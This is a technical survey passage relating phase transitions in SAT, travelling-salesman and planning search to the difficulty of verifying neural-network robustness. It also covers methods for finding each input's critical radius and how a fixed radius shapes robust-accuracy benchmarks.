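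In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor reported a peak in search effort for several NP-complete problems. One was finding a Hamilton circuit, a closed route along the edges of a graph that visits every node once. They ran a backtracking search on 20 random graphs for each setting, and the effort peaked at the number of edges where the chance of a circuit had just dropped to almost zero. They had less data on graph colouring, where they estimated each chance of a solution from about five trials and gave no results at the transition itself because those graphs took too long to solve.

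Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, ran large-scale experiments on random formulas. Their solver was a version of DPLL, which resembles branching on ReLU phases. It picks a variable, tries one value, simplifies the clauses, sets any variables whose values are now forced, and goes back to try the other value if a clause fails. Cook and Mitchell reproduce the curve for 3-SAT with 50 variables. Most formulas with a ratio of clauses to variables below 3 took very little work, and those with a ratio above 6 were only moderately harder. In between, the median number of DPLL calls rose sharply and peaked near the ratio where half the formulas are satisfiable.

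The curve has the same shape for newer solvers. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) plots it for MiniSat 2.2, which learns a new clause from each dead end it reaches. On formulas with 75 variables, the median number of decisions again peaked near 4.26 clauses per variable.

### Why formulas get easier on either side

A clause rules out one of the eight combinations of values for its three variables, so any given assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. The average number of satisfying assignments is therefore

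2ⁿ(7/8)^m

With 50 variables, the average number of solutions is about 2.3 million at a ratio of 3 clauses per variable, 500 at 4.26 and 0.0045 at 6. Near the threshold, many formulas have no solution, but a few have so many that the average is still 500.

When solutions are that plentiful, a solver can make many arbitrary choices and still find one. Cook and Mitchell describe a fast algorithm that almost always succeeds on large formulas with a ratio below 3.003. But a few formulas in the easy region take DPLL an extremely long time, apparently because it makes a bad choice early and has to search everything below that choice.

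The solver also affects where the difficulty begins. Vardi and others tested three solvers on random 3-SAT, including the integer-programming solver CPLEX. For each solver, they found a ratio at which the median running time changed from polynomial to exponential growth in n, and this ratio appeared to differ between solvers.

Above the threshold, a solver has to prove that no solution exists. Researchers usually measure such a proof by the number of resolution steps it needs. Resolution combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B", and a refutation repeats this until it reaches an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for any fixed ratio above the threshold, the shortest refutation of a random 3-SAT formula almost certainly has at least 2^(κn) steps, where the constant κ > 0 depends on the ratio. A DPLL search tree for an UNSAT formula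 converts into a refutation no larger than the tree, so DPLL also takes exponential time on these formulas.

The exponent shrinks as clauses are added. In *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas* (1998), Beame, Karp and colleagues studied a simple DPLL solver that always branches on variables in a fixed order. They proved that the logarithm of its tree size is within constant factors of n/Δ, where Δ is the ratio m/n. For resolution in general, they proved that the exponent is at least of order n/Δ^(4+δ), for any small δ above zero. They concluded that difficulty declines gradually above the threshold, with no isolated spike there.

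The decline is still large in practice. Cook and Mitchell report measurements showing that the average computation required by a highly refined DPLL solver grew roughly as 2^(n/19.5) near the transition and 2^(n/68) at higher ratios. Adding 100 variables multiplied the computation by about 35 near the transition, but by only 2.8 at the higher ratios.

### How the terms correspond

The counterexample in a robustness query plays the part of the satisfying assignment, and the other terms follow from that.

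| Random 3-SAT | Robustness query |
|---|---|
| Assignment of values | Input in the box |
| Satisfying assignment | Counterexample |
| Few clauses | Large ε |
| Many clauses | Small ε |
| Refutation | Proof of robustness |

A smaller box places more restrictions on a counterexample. In both problems, a proof remains valid as restrictions are added. A refutation still holds when clauses are added to the formula, so the shortest refutation cannot get longer. Likewise, a set of splits that proves robustness at one radius also proves it at any smaller radius.

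Heuristic search corresponds to the gradient attack. WalkSAT, a local search program, starts from a random assignment and changes one variable at a time, so it can never prove that a formula is UNSAT. In 1994, Selman and colleagues tried it on formulas with 2,000 variables and 4.24 clauses per variable, about half of which should be satisfiable. According to Cook and Mitchell, it solved about half of the formulas, in roughly an hour each, so it probably found a solution to most of the satisfiable ones. DPLL, which is a complete search, was impractically slow on many formulas at this ratio with much more than 400 variables. Finding a solution could therefore be far easier than a complete search, even at the peak.

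The comparison also helps explain why some queries just above ε* are hard to solve by search. Slaney and Walsh, in *Backbones in Optimization and Approximation*, describe the backbone of a formula, the set of variables that take the same value in every solution. If the solver assigns the wrong value to one of these variables, it enters a subtree without a solution and may have to search the whole subtree to find that out.

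The changed ten-input network, whose negative inputs count for slightly less (see the section on violated properties), also has a backbone. At 1.01ε*, every counterexample has all ten inputs positive, so all ten signs belong to the backbone. Just beyond that radius, any one of the ten inputs can be negative in a counterexample, so the backbone becomes empty. An empty backbone does not make a query easy, though, since 968 of the 1,024 sign patterns still contain no counterexample at 1.03ε*.

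### A threshold needs a population

A single formula has its own equivalent of ε*. If one adds random clauses one at a time, the formula stays satisfiable up to some point and is unsatisfiable from then on. This follows from the definition, just as the existence of ε* does. Random 3-SAT is remarkable because nearly all large formulas become unsatisfiable at almost the same ratio of clauses to variables.

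Istrate, in *Phase transitions and all that*, gives the formal condition, which translates directly to radii. Let ε₁₀, ε₅₀ and ε₉₀ be the radii at which 10%, 50% and 90% of the queries in a random population are violated. If the threshold is sharp, the relative width

(ε₉₀ − ε₁₀)/ε₅₀

tends to zero as the networks grow, and so does the width for any other pair of percentages placed symmetrically around 50%. Otherwise, each query still changes its answer at a definite radius, but the share of violated queries rises gradually.

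Random linear classifiers show that a sharp threshold is not automatic. Take two classes and let the score difference be w·x, with the n weights and the n coordinates of the reference input all drawn from a standard normal distribution. Count the predicted class as correct. Within the box, the lead can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so ε* is |w·x₀| divided by that sum. For large n, the numerator is typically around √n and the sum is about 0.8n, which gives

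- ε₁₀ ≈ 0.16/√n
- ε₅₀ ≈ 0.85/√n
- ε₉₀ ≈ 2.06/√n

All three radii shrink at the same rate, so the relative width stays at about 2.25 as n grows. Hidden ReLU layers might change this, but the definition of ε* does not imply that they would.

Difficulty can peak without a sharp threshold. Slaney and Walsh took one graph with 50 nodes, added edges one at a time, and measured the work needed to find the fewest colours that give neighbouring nodes different colours and to prove that no smaller number is enough. This minimum rose from two to seven, and the work peaked around the increases. Adding edges to a single graph is like increasing the radius around a single input.

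### What else the comparison gets wrong

The clause ratio predicts difficulty only within a given population of formulas. Cook and Mitchell report that when Bayardo and Schrag made every variable and its negation occur equally often, the transition moved from about 4.3 to 3.6 and the hard formulas became significantly harder. *Phase Transition and Network Structure in Realistic SAT Problems*, a student project by Kambhampati and Liu (2013), favoured variables that had already appeared often, or grouped related variables together. Both changes moved the transition to lower ratios.

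The ratio can be misleading when the formulas have enough structure. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, compared how many dead ends the solver Glucose reached on UNSAT formulas with about 60 variables. Random formulas with a ratio of 6 had a median of 43.5 dead ends. Formulas that encode parity constraints on a well-connected graph had a median of 5,550, though their ratio was only 2.67. On a ladder-shaped graph, with nearly the same ratio, the median was 117. Similarly, we can't tell how hard a query is from a radius of 0.012 alone, because the difficulty depends on the network and the input.

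A sharp threshold can also exist without hard instances around it. Random 2-SAT, with two variables per clause, has a proven threshold at one clause per variable, yet simple algorithms solve it in linear time. This counts against the conjecture by Cheeseman and colleagues that every NP-complete problem has a parameter whose critical value marks the hard instances, and that problems solvable in polynomial time have no such transition, or have one only at a bounded size. Istrate calls the conjectured connection inaccurate and proposes a narrower one, based on a set of forced variables closely related to the backbone. In 2-SAT, the share of variables in this set grows continuously from zero at the threshold. Istrate proved that in 3-SAT the share jumps, and that the causes of the jump also make refutations exponentially long.

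Robustness queries also differ from 3-SAT in that a smaller box has fewer unknowns, which are the phases of the unstable neurons, while a 3-SAT formula has n variables at any ratio. In a very small box, the network is usually linear and a single pass proves robustness. In 3-SAT, refutations stay exponential at every fixed ratio, and Beame and colleagues' upper bound becomes polynomial only when the ratio grows about as fast as n/log n.

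The difference also matters on the violated side. Removing clauses leaves more solutions among the same 2ⁿ assignments, whereas increasing ε adds unstable neurons as well as counterexamples. The PCAMNIST experiment is a better match for 3-SAT than a radius sweep because it varied the required lead and kept the box fixed.

### Asking whether a solution lies within a bound

The critical radius ε* is the shortest distance from x₀ at which the class changes, so finding it is an optimisation problem. The query at radius ε is the decision version of this problem. It checks only whether some input within distance ε changes the class, which is the same as checking whether ε* is at most ε, leaving aside how to count a tie.

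The travelling salesman problem has the same two versions. One is to find the shortest tour through n cities, and the other is to decide whether a tour of length l or less exists. Svenson and Nordahl (1999), in *Relaxation in graph coloring and satisfiability problems*, point out that only the second version has a natural equivalent of the clause ratio, which is l. Tours correspond to inputs with a different class, the length of a tour to the distance from x₀, and the length of the shortest tour to ε*. A large l, like a large radius, allows many solutions.

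Gent and Walsh (1996), in *The TSP phase transition*, measured the difficulty of the decision version. They placed between 6 and 30 cities at random in a square and ran branch and bound on 1,000 instances for each setting. The algorithm builds tours city by city and abandons a partial tour when its length, plus a lower bound on the rest, exceeds the length limit. With 6 or 12 cities, the median search was always short. With 18, 24 and 30 cities, it peaked clearly at the limit where half the instances had a short enough tour. For 30 cities in a square of side 1,000, their formula puts this peak at a limit of about 4,600, close to the average shortest tour length of 4,590.

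The peak also appeared when Gent and Walsh drew 1,000 random sets of 24 cities from the capitals of the 48 contiguous US states, although the searches were typically longer. They then tried simulated annealing, a heuristic that, like an attack, can find a solution but cannot prove that none exists. The work it needed rose rapidly as the limit came down towards the transition. As in 3-SAT, the slowest of the 1,000 searches could take orders of magnitude more work than the median.

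These curves group instances by the limit, not by how far the limit is from each instance's shortest tour. The two groupings are nearly the same here because the shortest tours have similar lengths. The standard deviation of those lengths falls from 17% of the mean with 6 cities to 6% with 30, whereas the relative spread of ε* in the random linear classifiers never narrows.

*Search and Phase Transitions*, by Slaney, Thiébaux and Walsh, summarises research that relates the difficulty of a decision problem to the distance between its bound and the optimum. In 1998, Slaney and Thiébaux derived an expression for this difficulty from that distance and the difficulty of finding the optimum. They tested it on Blocks World, a planning problem of rearranging towers of blocks in as few moves as possible, and it predicted difficulty much more accurately than earlier accounts. In 2000, Thiébaux, Slaney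 and Kilby used decision problems to estimate how hard the full optimisation would be. The decision problems were typically much easier unless the bound was very close to the optimum, and solving them took only a few per cent of the work of optimisation.

### The two sides of the optimum

Gent and Walsh explain that finding the shortest tour answers two decision problems. If tour lengths are whole numbers and the shortest is l, then a tour of length l exists and one of length l − 1 does not, so the two problems lie on either side of the point where the answer changes. Crawford and Auton (1996) make the same connection in logic, where showing that an over-constrained formula has no solution corresponds to showing that a solution is optimal.

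Slaney and Walsh tested both questions on the same instances. From 9,000 random Blocks World problems with 100 blocks, they selected 335 whose hard core was the same size. For each, they asked whether a plan of the optimal length existed and whether a plan one move shorter existed. Problems with larger backbones tended to need more work on the first question and slightly less on the second. In their travelling salesman experiments, with 20 cities, they attribute the pattern to the number of near-optimal tours. When there are many, the solver finds one easily but must search in many places before it can rule out a better one.

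The two ten-input networks behave the same way under interval bounds. In the original network, the lead reaches zero at all 1,024 corners at ε*, so the verifier finds a counterexample just above ε* after ten splits, while a proof at 0.99ε* takes 1,023 splits. In the changed network, the lead reaches zero at only one corner at ε*, and finding that corner can take about as many splits as a proof. The number of inputs that come close to changing the class can therefore affect which side of ε* is harder.

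The comparison with the travelling salesman problem is also imperfect. In the travelling salesman search, the lower bound on the rest of a tour does not depend on the limit l, so changing l only changes when the search can stop. The usual verifier computes its intervals from ε, so changing the radius changes every bound in the tree. Since the robustness question has the same form as the travelling salesman question, a verifier could instead search one large fixed box for the nearest change of class and stop as soon as its bounds placed ε* on one side of ε. However, those bounds would be looser, because the large box has more unstable neurons.

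Distances are also continuous, unlike whole-number tour lengths, so there is no closest query below ε*.

### What a test on random networks would need

The radius sweeps described earlier cannot show whether random networks have a sharp threshold, because they did not test progressively larger networks. Verification researchers also haven't agreed on a standard population of random instances, as SAT researchers did with uniform 3-SAT. The SAT ReLU benchmark could reproduce a known transition, since its networks encode random formulas. But changing the number of clauses changes the network and not the input box, so the threshold would be in the clause ratio, not in ε.

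A proper test needs a rule for how the networks grow. One option is to fix the number of layers, widen each hidden layer in proportion to the number of inputs, and scale the random weights so that typical neuron values stay the same size. The reference inputs also need a fixed distribution. The range of radii tested must shift with the critical radii, which shrink as 1/√n in the linear example. Researchers would then measure the share of violated queries at each network size and check whether the relative width of the transition keeps falling as the networks grow.

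Gent and Walsh estimated their probabilities to within about 3% using 1,000 instances per setting. Using the same number at each of 20 radii for five network sizes would require 100,000 queries. Time-outs are a serious problem because dropping unanswered queries would distort the measured share of violations at the radii where that share changes. An exact solver could settle every query for small networks. For larger ones, counting either all or none of the unanswered queries as violations would give upper and lower limits on the share.

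The experiment should also plot the number of subproblems against ε and, separately, against ε/ε*. If the threshold is sharp, the two plots should look increasingly alike as the networks grow, because most queries would have nearly the same ε*. If the threshold is not sharp, only the plot against ε/ε* could show a narrow peak.

A result for networks with random weights might not hold for trained networks, because training adjusts the weights jointly and is often designed to increase the margin. Repeating the test on networks of increasing width, all trained on the same data with the same settings, would show whether it holds.

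## Finding the critical radius when the decisive queries are the slowest

A verifier checks one radius at a time, but a user who wants to know how robust a network is around an input needs ε*, which is usually found by binary search. The search keeps an interval whose lower end has been proved robust and whose upper end has a known counterexample. It queries the midpoint, moves the lower end there if the answer is UNSAT or the upper end if it is SAT, and repeats until the interval is narrow enough.

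If binary search starts with an interval of width W, query number t lies within W/2^t of the critical radius ε*. With W = 0.4, the fifth query is at most 0.0125 away and the eighth at most 0.0016. The search therefore moves towards the hardest radii. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) treats binary search as the baseline to beat, because its calls to the verifier take a lot of computation and repeat some of the same work.

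Some of this computation is unavoidable. To place ε* in an interval of width δ, a method needs a proof at a radius no more than δ below ε* and a counterexample no more than δ above it. The shortest proof at that radius is at least as long as the shortest one at any smaller radius. A method can reduce this work by making the proof faster to find, or by accepting a larger δ and querying farther from ε*. Any other change can save time only on the rest of the search.

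### A search with a time-out in it

Suppose a verifier with interval bounds searches for the original ten-input network's critical radius, which is 0.1. The user knows a counterexample at 0.3, and the time limit allows 600 leaves. Violated queries take ten splits each.

| Query | Radius | Answer | Leaves in a full proof | ε* lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1500 | violated | – | 0 and 0.1500 |
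| 2 | 0.0750 | robust | 128 | 0.0750 and 0.1500 |
| 3 | 0.1125 | violated | – | 0.0750 and 0.1125 |
| 4 | 0.0938 | time-out | 1,024 | 0.0750 and 0.1125 |
| 5 | 0.0844 | robust | 512 | 0.0844 and 0.1125 |
| 6 | 0.1031 | violated | – | 0.0844 and 0.1031 |
| 7 | 0.0891 | robust | 512 | 0.0891 and 0.1031 |
| 8 | 0.0984 | time-out | 1,024 | 0.0891 and 0.1031 |

The time-out at query 4 leaves it unclear which half of the interval to discard, so the search has to continue on both sides of the unanswered radius. After eight queries, the interval is 0.014 wide, or 14% of the critical radius. It would have been 0.0012 wide if every query had been answered. More queries would not help much. 600 leaves are enough only for radii below 0.0909, so the lower end of the interval can never pass that value.

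The user should report the whole interval. Counting the time-out at 0.0938 as a violation would give an upper bound below the true critical radius. Bosman and colleagues are similarly cautious in their 2025 study of robustness distributions. If unanswered radii lie between the last proof and the first counterexample, they record the radius of the last proof as a lower bound on ε*.

### Narrowing the interval before the first exact query

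Bracketing starts the search from a certified lower bound and an attack upper bound, both of which take little compute to find. A single pass of the relaxation needs no branching, so a user can repeat it at many radii to find the largest one at which it proves robustness. A user can also run a gradient attack at smaller and smaller radii until it finds no adversarial example.

In the ten-input example, one pass with interval bounds proves robustness at any radius below 0.05. Suppose the attack finds a counterexample at 0.101. The search then starts with an interval about a sixth as wide as before. Its first two queries, at 0.0755 and 0.0883, need 128 and 512 leaves, and the third, at 0.0946, times out. Bracketing has removed some queries far from ε*, most of which were fast anyway, but the hardest queries are as slow as before.

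The saving is larger for a verifier that doesn't run its own attack. SYMPHONY, the mixed-integer solver from the radius sweep on MNIST networks, ran for an hour without returning an answer at many radii where the robustness property was probably violated. An upper bound from an attack would have made those queries unnecessary.

A good attack also helps the user choose which radii to query exactly. On the small networks that Marro and Lombardi tested, the best of seven attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest change of class by only 2% to 5% on average. If an attack is that accurate, a proof at 95% of the attack radius would locate ε* to within about 5% without any other exact query. In the example, this single query at 0.096 needs 1,024 leaves. Binary search would run two other queries first, which need another 640 leaves in total. But if the query at 0.096 timed out, the user would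 have only the weak bound of 0.05.

### Running several radii at once

A slow query holds up an ordinary binary search because the next radius depends on its answer. Bosman and colleagues run k queries in parallel using k-binary search, a variant based on earlier work by Cicalese and others. The search divides the interval into k + 1 equal parts and queries the radii between them. If it proves robustness at one radius, it cancels the queries still running at smaller radii, and if it finds a counterexample, it cancels those at larger radii. When a query finishes without settling the others, the search uses the free processor for a new radius in the remaining range.

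The experiments used 12 fully connected MNIST networks and the first 100 training images, excluding those each network misclassified. The 200 candidate radii ran from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Each query ran on one processor core with a one-hour limit. The averages below are per search, where a search covers one image on one network.

| Queries in parallel (k) | Queries run | Wall-clock time (s) | CPU time (s) | Time-outs |
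|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 9,781 | 10,162 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 6,717 | 12,750 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5,574 | 19,582 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 4,433 | 27,234 | 1.46 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 5,878 | 15,657 | 0.19 |

With k = 8, a search finished 2.2 times faster than with k = 1 but used 2.7 times as much processor time. Running two queries in parallel (k = 2) was a better trade-off, reducing search time by 31% while using 25% more processor time. Search time rose again at k = 16, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to memory, because each additional query leaves less for the others. All values of k led to the same critical radii.

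An ordinary binary search over 200 radii needs at most eight queries if every query gets an answer. The searches averaged 12.7 queries, and the longest took 74, because some queries ended without an answer. Of the 107,495 queries in the comparison, 6,205 ran out of memory and 3,432 timed out.

Cancellation is of limited help with the slowest queries. Only a proof at a larger radius can make a robust query redundant, and that proof is usually harder still. Only a counterexample at a smaller radius can make a violated query redundant, and smaller boxes usually contain fewer counterexamples. The rule therefore tends to cancel the easier of two queries, unless the harder one happens to finish first. k-binary search uses more processors to shorten the wait near the critical radius, but the queries there remain as hard as before.

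The final intervals were still tight for almost all inputs. With k = 2, time-outs and errors left a gap in 61 of 2,301 searches (2.7%) across training and test images. The grid helped because a search can stop once it has answers at two neighbouring radii. But the grid step of 0.002 is 10% of a critical radius near 0.02, and a finer grid would have required queries closer to the critical radius, where they are slowest.

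For the harder networks that classify images from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, Bosman and colleagues switched to α,β-CROWN on graphics processors. They returned to running one query at a time because they could not reliably coordinate parallel queries on those processors or stop them midway. They concluded that complete verification was too computationally demanding to give dependable distributions of critical radii for those two datasets.

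### Minimising the distance directly

Instead of asking about one radius after another, a solver can minimise the distance itself, as one of VeriStress-GT's construction methods does. For each rival class k, the problem is

minimise d, subject to −d ≤ x_i − x₀,i ≤ d for every coordinate i, and f_y(x) ≤ f_k(x)

together with the constraints that describe the network. The smallest d over all rivals is ε*. MIPVerify solves this as a mixed-integer program. Strong and colleagues built a second tool, MarabouOpt, by turning the verifier Marabou into an optimiser.

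MarabouOpt still branches on the phases of neurons. In each subproblem it solves a linear program that leaves out part of the ReLU constraints, so the resulting distance can only be too small. The tool then does one of three things:

- if the distance is no smaller than that of the closest counterexample so far, it discards the subproblem
- if the solution also satisfies the missing ReLU constraints, it is a real counterexample and becomes the new closest one
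- otherwise, it splits another neuron.

A counterexample would end a robustness query, but here it only lets the solver discard more of the remaining subproblems.

Strong and colleagues report that MarabouOpt ran faster than binary search with a verifier, and that MarabouOpt and MIPVerify each did better on different problems. Their 2020 comparison doesn't include current verifiers that run on graphics processors. Bosman and colleagues chose k-binary search over direct minimisation partly because a search can use any verifier, including the newest.

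Direct minimisation still faces the peak in difficulty, because the solver must prove that no closer counterexample exists, which amounts to proving robustness just below ε*. But it does this once, instead of repeating much of the work at several radii. If it runs out of time, the distance to the closest counterexample found and the lowest remaining bound still give an interval for ε*.

It can also make the problem harder, because the solver has to compute the neurons' intervals over a larger box. The ten-input network shows how much this can cost. If the box has radius B, the triangle relaxation lets each pair of ReLUs contribute B to the sum, even when the input itself is close to zero. After splits on j inputs, a counterexample in the relaxation needs jd + (10 − j)B ≥ 1, so the lower bound on the distance is

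d ≥ (1 − (10 − j)B)/j

or zero if that is negative.

| Inputs split (leaves) | Lower bound, B = 0.2 | Lower bound, B = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (2) | 0 | 0.091 |
| 2 (4) | 0 | 0.096 |
| 5 (32) | 0 | 0.099 |
| 8 (256) | 0.075 | 0.0998 |
| 10 (1,024) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the larger box, the first 32 leaves give the solver no useful bound. With a box set by an attack at 0.101, two leaves are enough to prove a lower bound of 0.091. A robustness query with the same relaxation needs no splits here, so bracketing helps a minimiser much more than it helps binary search.

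Strong and colleagues also describe a method that does not depend on the margin, because it never relies on a loose bound. It uses verifiers that compute the exact set of outputs a network can produce, piece by piece, and record the input region that produces each piece. Solving a convex program for each region gives the closest counterexample in that region, and the smallest of these distances is ε*. However, the method has to process every piece, and the number of pieces can be exponential in the size of the network.

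### Passing conflicts to smaller radii

Queries in a radius search share the same network and reference input, so work from one can help with the next. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts, which are combinations of neuron phases that the verifier has shown to contain no counterexample. The changed ten-input network, whose negative inputs count for slightly less, has 968 sign patterns without a counterexample at a radius of 0.103. None of them can contain one at the smaller radius of 0.101 either, so the verifier can skip any it has already ruled out.

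Elsaleh and colleagues proved that a conflict remains valid when the radius shrinks. It may become invalid when the radius grows, so each query inherits conflicts only from earlier queries at larger radii. A separate SAT solver checks the phases fixed so far against the inherited conflicts and can immediately close a subproblem or deduce another neuron's phase.

A completed proof produces many conflicts, but binary search then moves to larger radii, where it cannot safely reuse them. The conflicts it can reuse come from queries at radii above the current one that either found a counterexample only after some branching or timed out. A better attack reduces the benefit of reuse, because queries in which it finds a counterexample before any branching leave no conflicts.

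The measured gain was modest. Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and searched for the critical radius of each of 1,000 MNIST test inputs on one network, to a precision of 0.001. The average time per input fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. Each search recorded 107 conflicts on average, but these closed a subproblem or fixed a phase only about eight times. Reuse reduces the work on queries near the peak, but more than 80% of the inputs were still not solved within the time limit.

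### Starting from an earlier search tree

Besides conflicts, a warm start can reuse the search tree and the additional constraints the solver derived. In their 2026 study, Bosman and colleagues saved both from SYMPHONY and started the next query from them. Everything saved stays valid at a smaller radius, although the bounds may be loose. At a larger radius, some bounds and constraints may no longer hold, and the solver may have to reopen subproblems it had closed.

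The tree can still be useful in that direction. Each constraint in a linear program has a constant on its right-hand side. Solving a subproblem gives a dual value for each constraint, and the solver can use these values to calculate a valid lower bound for any other right-hand sides. If the radius appears only in those constants, the solver can calculate a bound at the new radius for every saved leaf this way and reopen only the leaves whose bound is no longer high enough. A verifier that recomputes the neurons' intervals also changes other coefficients, so it must calculate new bounds without this shortcut.

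With interval bounds, the ten-input network needs 256 leaves at a radius of 0.08 and 512 at 0.09. A fresh search at 0.09 makes 511 splits. A search that starts from the 0.08 tree recomputes the bounds for its 256 leaves, finds that they all fail, and splits each leaf once. It produces a tree of the same size with only 256 new splits, because it reuses the 255 splits from the earlier search.

The savings on trained networks were much larger. For pairs of robust queries that differed only in radius, the average times on the three MNIST networks were:

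| Network | Without warm start (s) | With warm start (s) |
|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 538 | 16 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | 730 | 83 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 503 | 21 |

Warm starts from a robust query at another radius also solved 170 of the 474 queries that had timed out, and warm starts from a violated query solved 21 more. The 170 came from two networks and took an average of 341 seconds on one and 877 on the other, well under the one-hour limit. The limit had hidden how high the peak in solving time was for these queries, and the warm start lowered it. These times exclude the earlier query, which is reasonable in a radius search because the search has already run it.

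SYMPHONY crashed on 67 pairs of robust queries and completed 1,780. On the 120 pairs of violated queries, the method raised the average time from 142 to 731 seconds and made 116 pairs slower. This slowdown matters less in practice, because a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger radius, so those radii need no new query, and an attack can look for counterexamples at smaller radii.

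Warm starts have the best evidence of any remedy for lowering the peak itself, but so far that evidence comes only from SYMPHONY. Its looser bounds may produce search trees that current verifiers would not need. Bosman and colleagues leave testing warm starts in a verifier such as α,β-CROWN to future work.

### Giving up early on hopeless queries

If a query is going to time out, the search gains nothing by waiting for the limit. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a classifier to recognise such queries while they run. Every ten seconds it uses the current bounds, the number of open and closed subproblems, the depth of the tree and several other measurements to predict whether the query will finish within 600 seconds. It stops the run if it is at least 99% confident that the query will not finish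 in that time.

Stopping queries that a classifier predicted would time out reduced running time by 64% on average across three verifiers and 11 benchmarks. Of the queries still running at the first check, the classifier stopped 84% of those that would have timed out and wrongly stopped 5% of those that would have finished. On one benchmark of 500 queries, α,β-CROWN's total fell from 51.7 to 2.5 hours of GPU time, and it solved 192 queries instead of 193. On another, early stopping reduced the time by only 20% and left ten more queries unsolved.

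Early termination reduces the time spent on queries near the critical radius but doesn't make them easier to solve. Stopping a query early leaves the same interval as a time-out, so if the query would have finished within the time limit, the interval ends up wider than necessary. How much time a radius search would save depends on how often its queries time out. In the k-binary experiment with k = 1, each search had 0.10 time-outs on average. With a one-hour limit, these account for at most about 360 of the 10,162 seconds of processor time, so nearly all the time went to queries that did not time out. The savings could be much larger on networks where most queries near ε* time out.

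Kaulen and colleagues simulated the method on recorded runs, with the radius fixed in advance for each benchmark. A radius search would give the classifier many more queries close to the boundary, so the classifier might need new training data. Collecting that data means running a set of queries to the full time limit.

### Choosing which radii to query

If every query takes the same time, the midpoint is the best choice, because either answer halves the interval. If queries near ε* take far longer, a radius further from ε* may give more information per unit of time. Streeter and Smith (2007), in *Using Decision Procedures Efficiently for Optimization*, studied the general problem of finding an optimum by repeatedly asking whether a solution with objective value at most k exists. They note that the time per question generally varies widely with k, and present a strategy with theoretical guarantees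 for choosing the questions. They used it to find plans provably close to optimal, and to improve the known upper and lower bounds in job-shop scheduling, the task of ordering jobs on machines.

Rintanen's *Evaluation Strategies for Planning as Satisfiability* reports a related benefit in planning. The standard method tests whether a plan of one step exists, then two, and so on, and must prove each length impossible before trying the next. Working on several lengths at once, either in parallel or by switching between them, was often much faster, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, though the resulting plan might not be the shortest.

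A simple way to apply the same idea to radii is to start with a short time limit and double it only when the search can no longer narrow the interval. In the ten-input example with interval bounds, a limit of 150 leaves is enough to prove radii up to 0.0769. A limit of 300 extends this to 0.0833, one of 600 to 0.0909, and one of 1,200 to every radius below 0.1. Violated radii take only ten splits, so under any of these limits the search can lower the upper end of the interval to just above 0.1.

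A user who needs ε* only to within about 10% can stop at 600 leaves and never run a query to completion at the peak, but one who needs it to within 1% must explore the full tree of 1,024 leaves. Nobody appears to have compared this kind of schedule with ordinary binary search on trained networks.

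## How the choice of radius shapes benchmarks and robustness figures

Most studies fix one radius instead of searching for each input's critical radius ε*. They run one query per input and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within that radius. Because ε* differs between inputs, the same radius can be far below ε* for one image and almost equal to it for another. The number of slow queries therefore depends on how many inputs have a critical radius close to the fixed one.

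### How critical radii vary across inputs

Bosman and colleagues used the k-binary searches described in the previous section to obtain a distribution of critical radii for each of 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks. For 11 of them, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of ε* follows a bell curve, so a few inputs are several times as robust as the median input.

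The exact shape of the distribution is uncertain. With 400 other images on five of the networks, the same test no longer supported a log-normal distribution. Bosman and colleagues think the test is too strict for large samples of discrete data, but a larger sample can also reveal real departures from log-normality that would be missed with 100 images. The results for most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks did not fit a log-normal distribution either.

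The fitted curve is still good enough for a rough estimate. For mnist-net_256x2, one of the networks in the radius sweep described earlier, the critical radii on training images have a mean of 0.037 and a standard deviation of 0.015. The logarithm of ε* then has a standard deviation σ of

σ = √ln(1 + (0.015/0.037)²) ≈ 0.39

and the median critical radius is about 0.034. The share of inputs whose critical radius is within 10% of a chosen radius r is

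Φ(ln(1.1r/0.034)/σ) − Φ(ln(0.9r/0.034)/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The table gives this share for several radii, along with the shares on either side.

| Chosen radius | ε* more than 10% below it | ε* within 10% of it | ε* more than 10% above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 0.020 | 5% | 8% | 87% |
| 0.034 | 39% | 20% | 41% |
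| 0.040 | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| 0.080 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

Suppose a query takes an hour if ε* is within 10% of the radius and a minute otherwise. For the same network and images, the average time per query is then 1.3 minutes at a radius of 0.012 and 13 minutes at 0.034. The 10% limit is arbitrary, since nobody has measured how wide the slow range is on trained networks, and real running times change more gradually. The estimate depends little on the sample. With the mean and standard deviation from the 400 other images, the share of images whose ε* is within 10% of 0.034 is 19% instead of 20%.

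If critical radii follow a log-normal distribution, at most about 0.08/σ of them lie within 10% of any one radius, where σ is the standard deviation of the log radius. Many queries in a population are therefore hard at the same radius when its critical radii are closely clustered, but not when they are more spread out.

A fixed radius also complicates comparisons between networks. A radius of 0.04 is near the critical radius for about 19% of inputs on mnist-net_256x2 but only 10% on relu_9_200, whose median critical radius is about 0.064. The radius can even change which of two networks has the higher robust accuracy. Bosman and colleagues found that at 0.012, mnist-net had a robust accuracy of 100% and relu_4_1024 had 93%. At 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%.

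### Proved, refuted and unknown inputs

At a fixed radius, the share of inputs proved robust is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the share with no counterexample found is an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the share of inputs whose queries ended without an answer.

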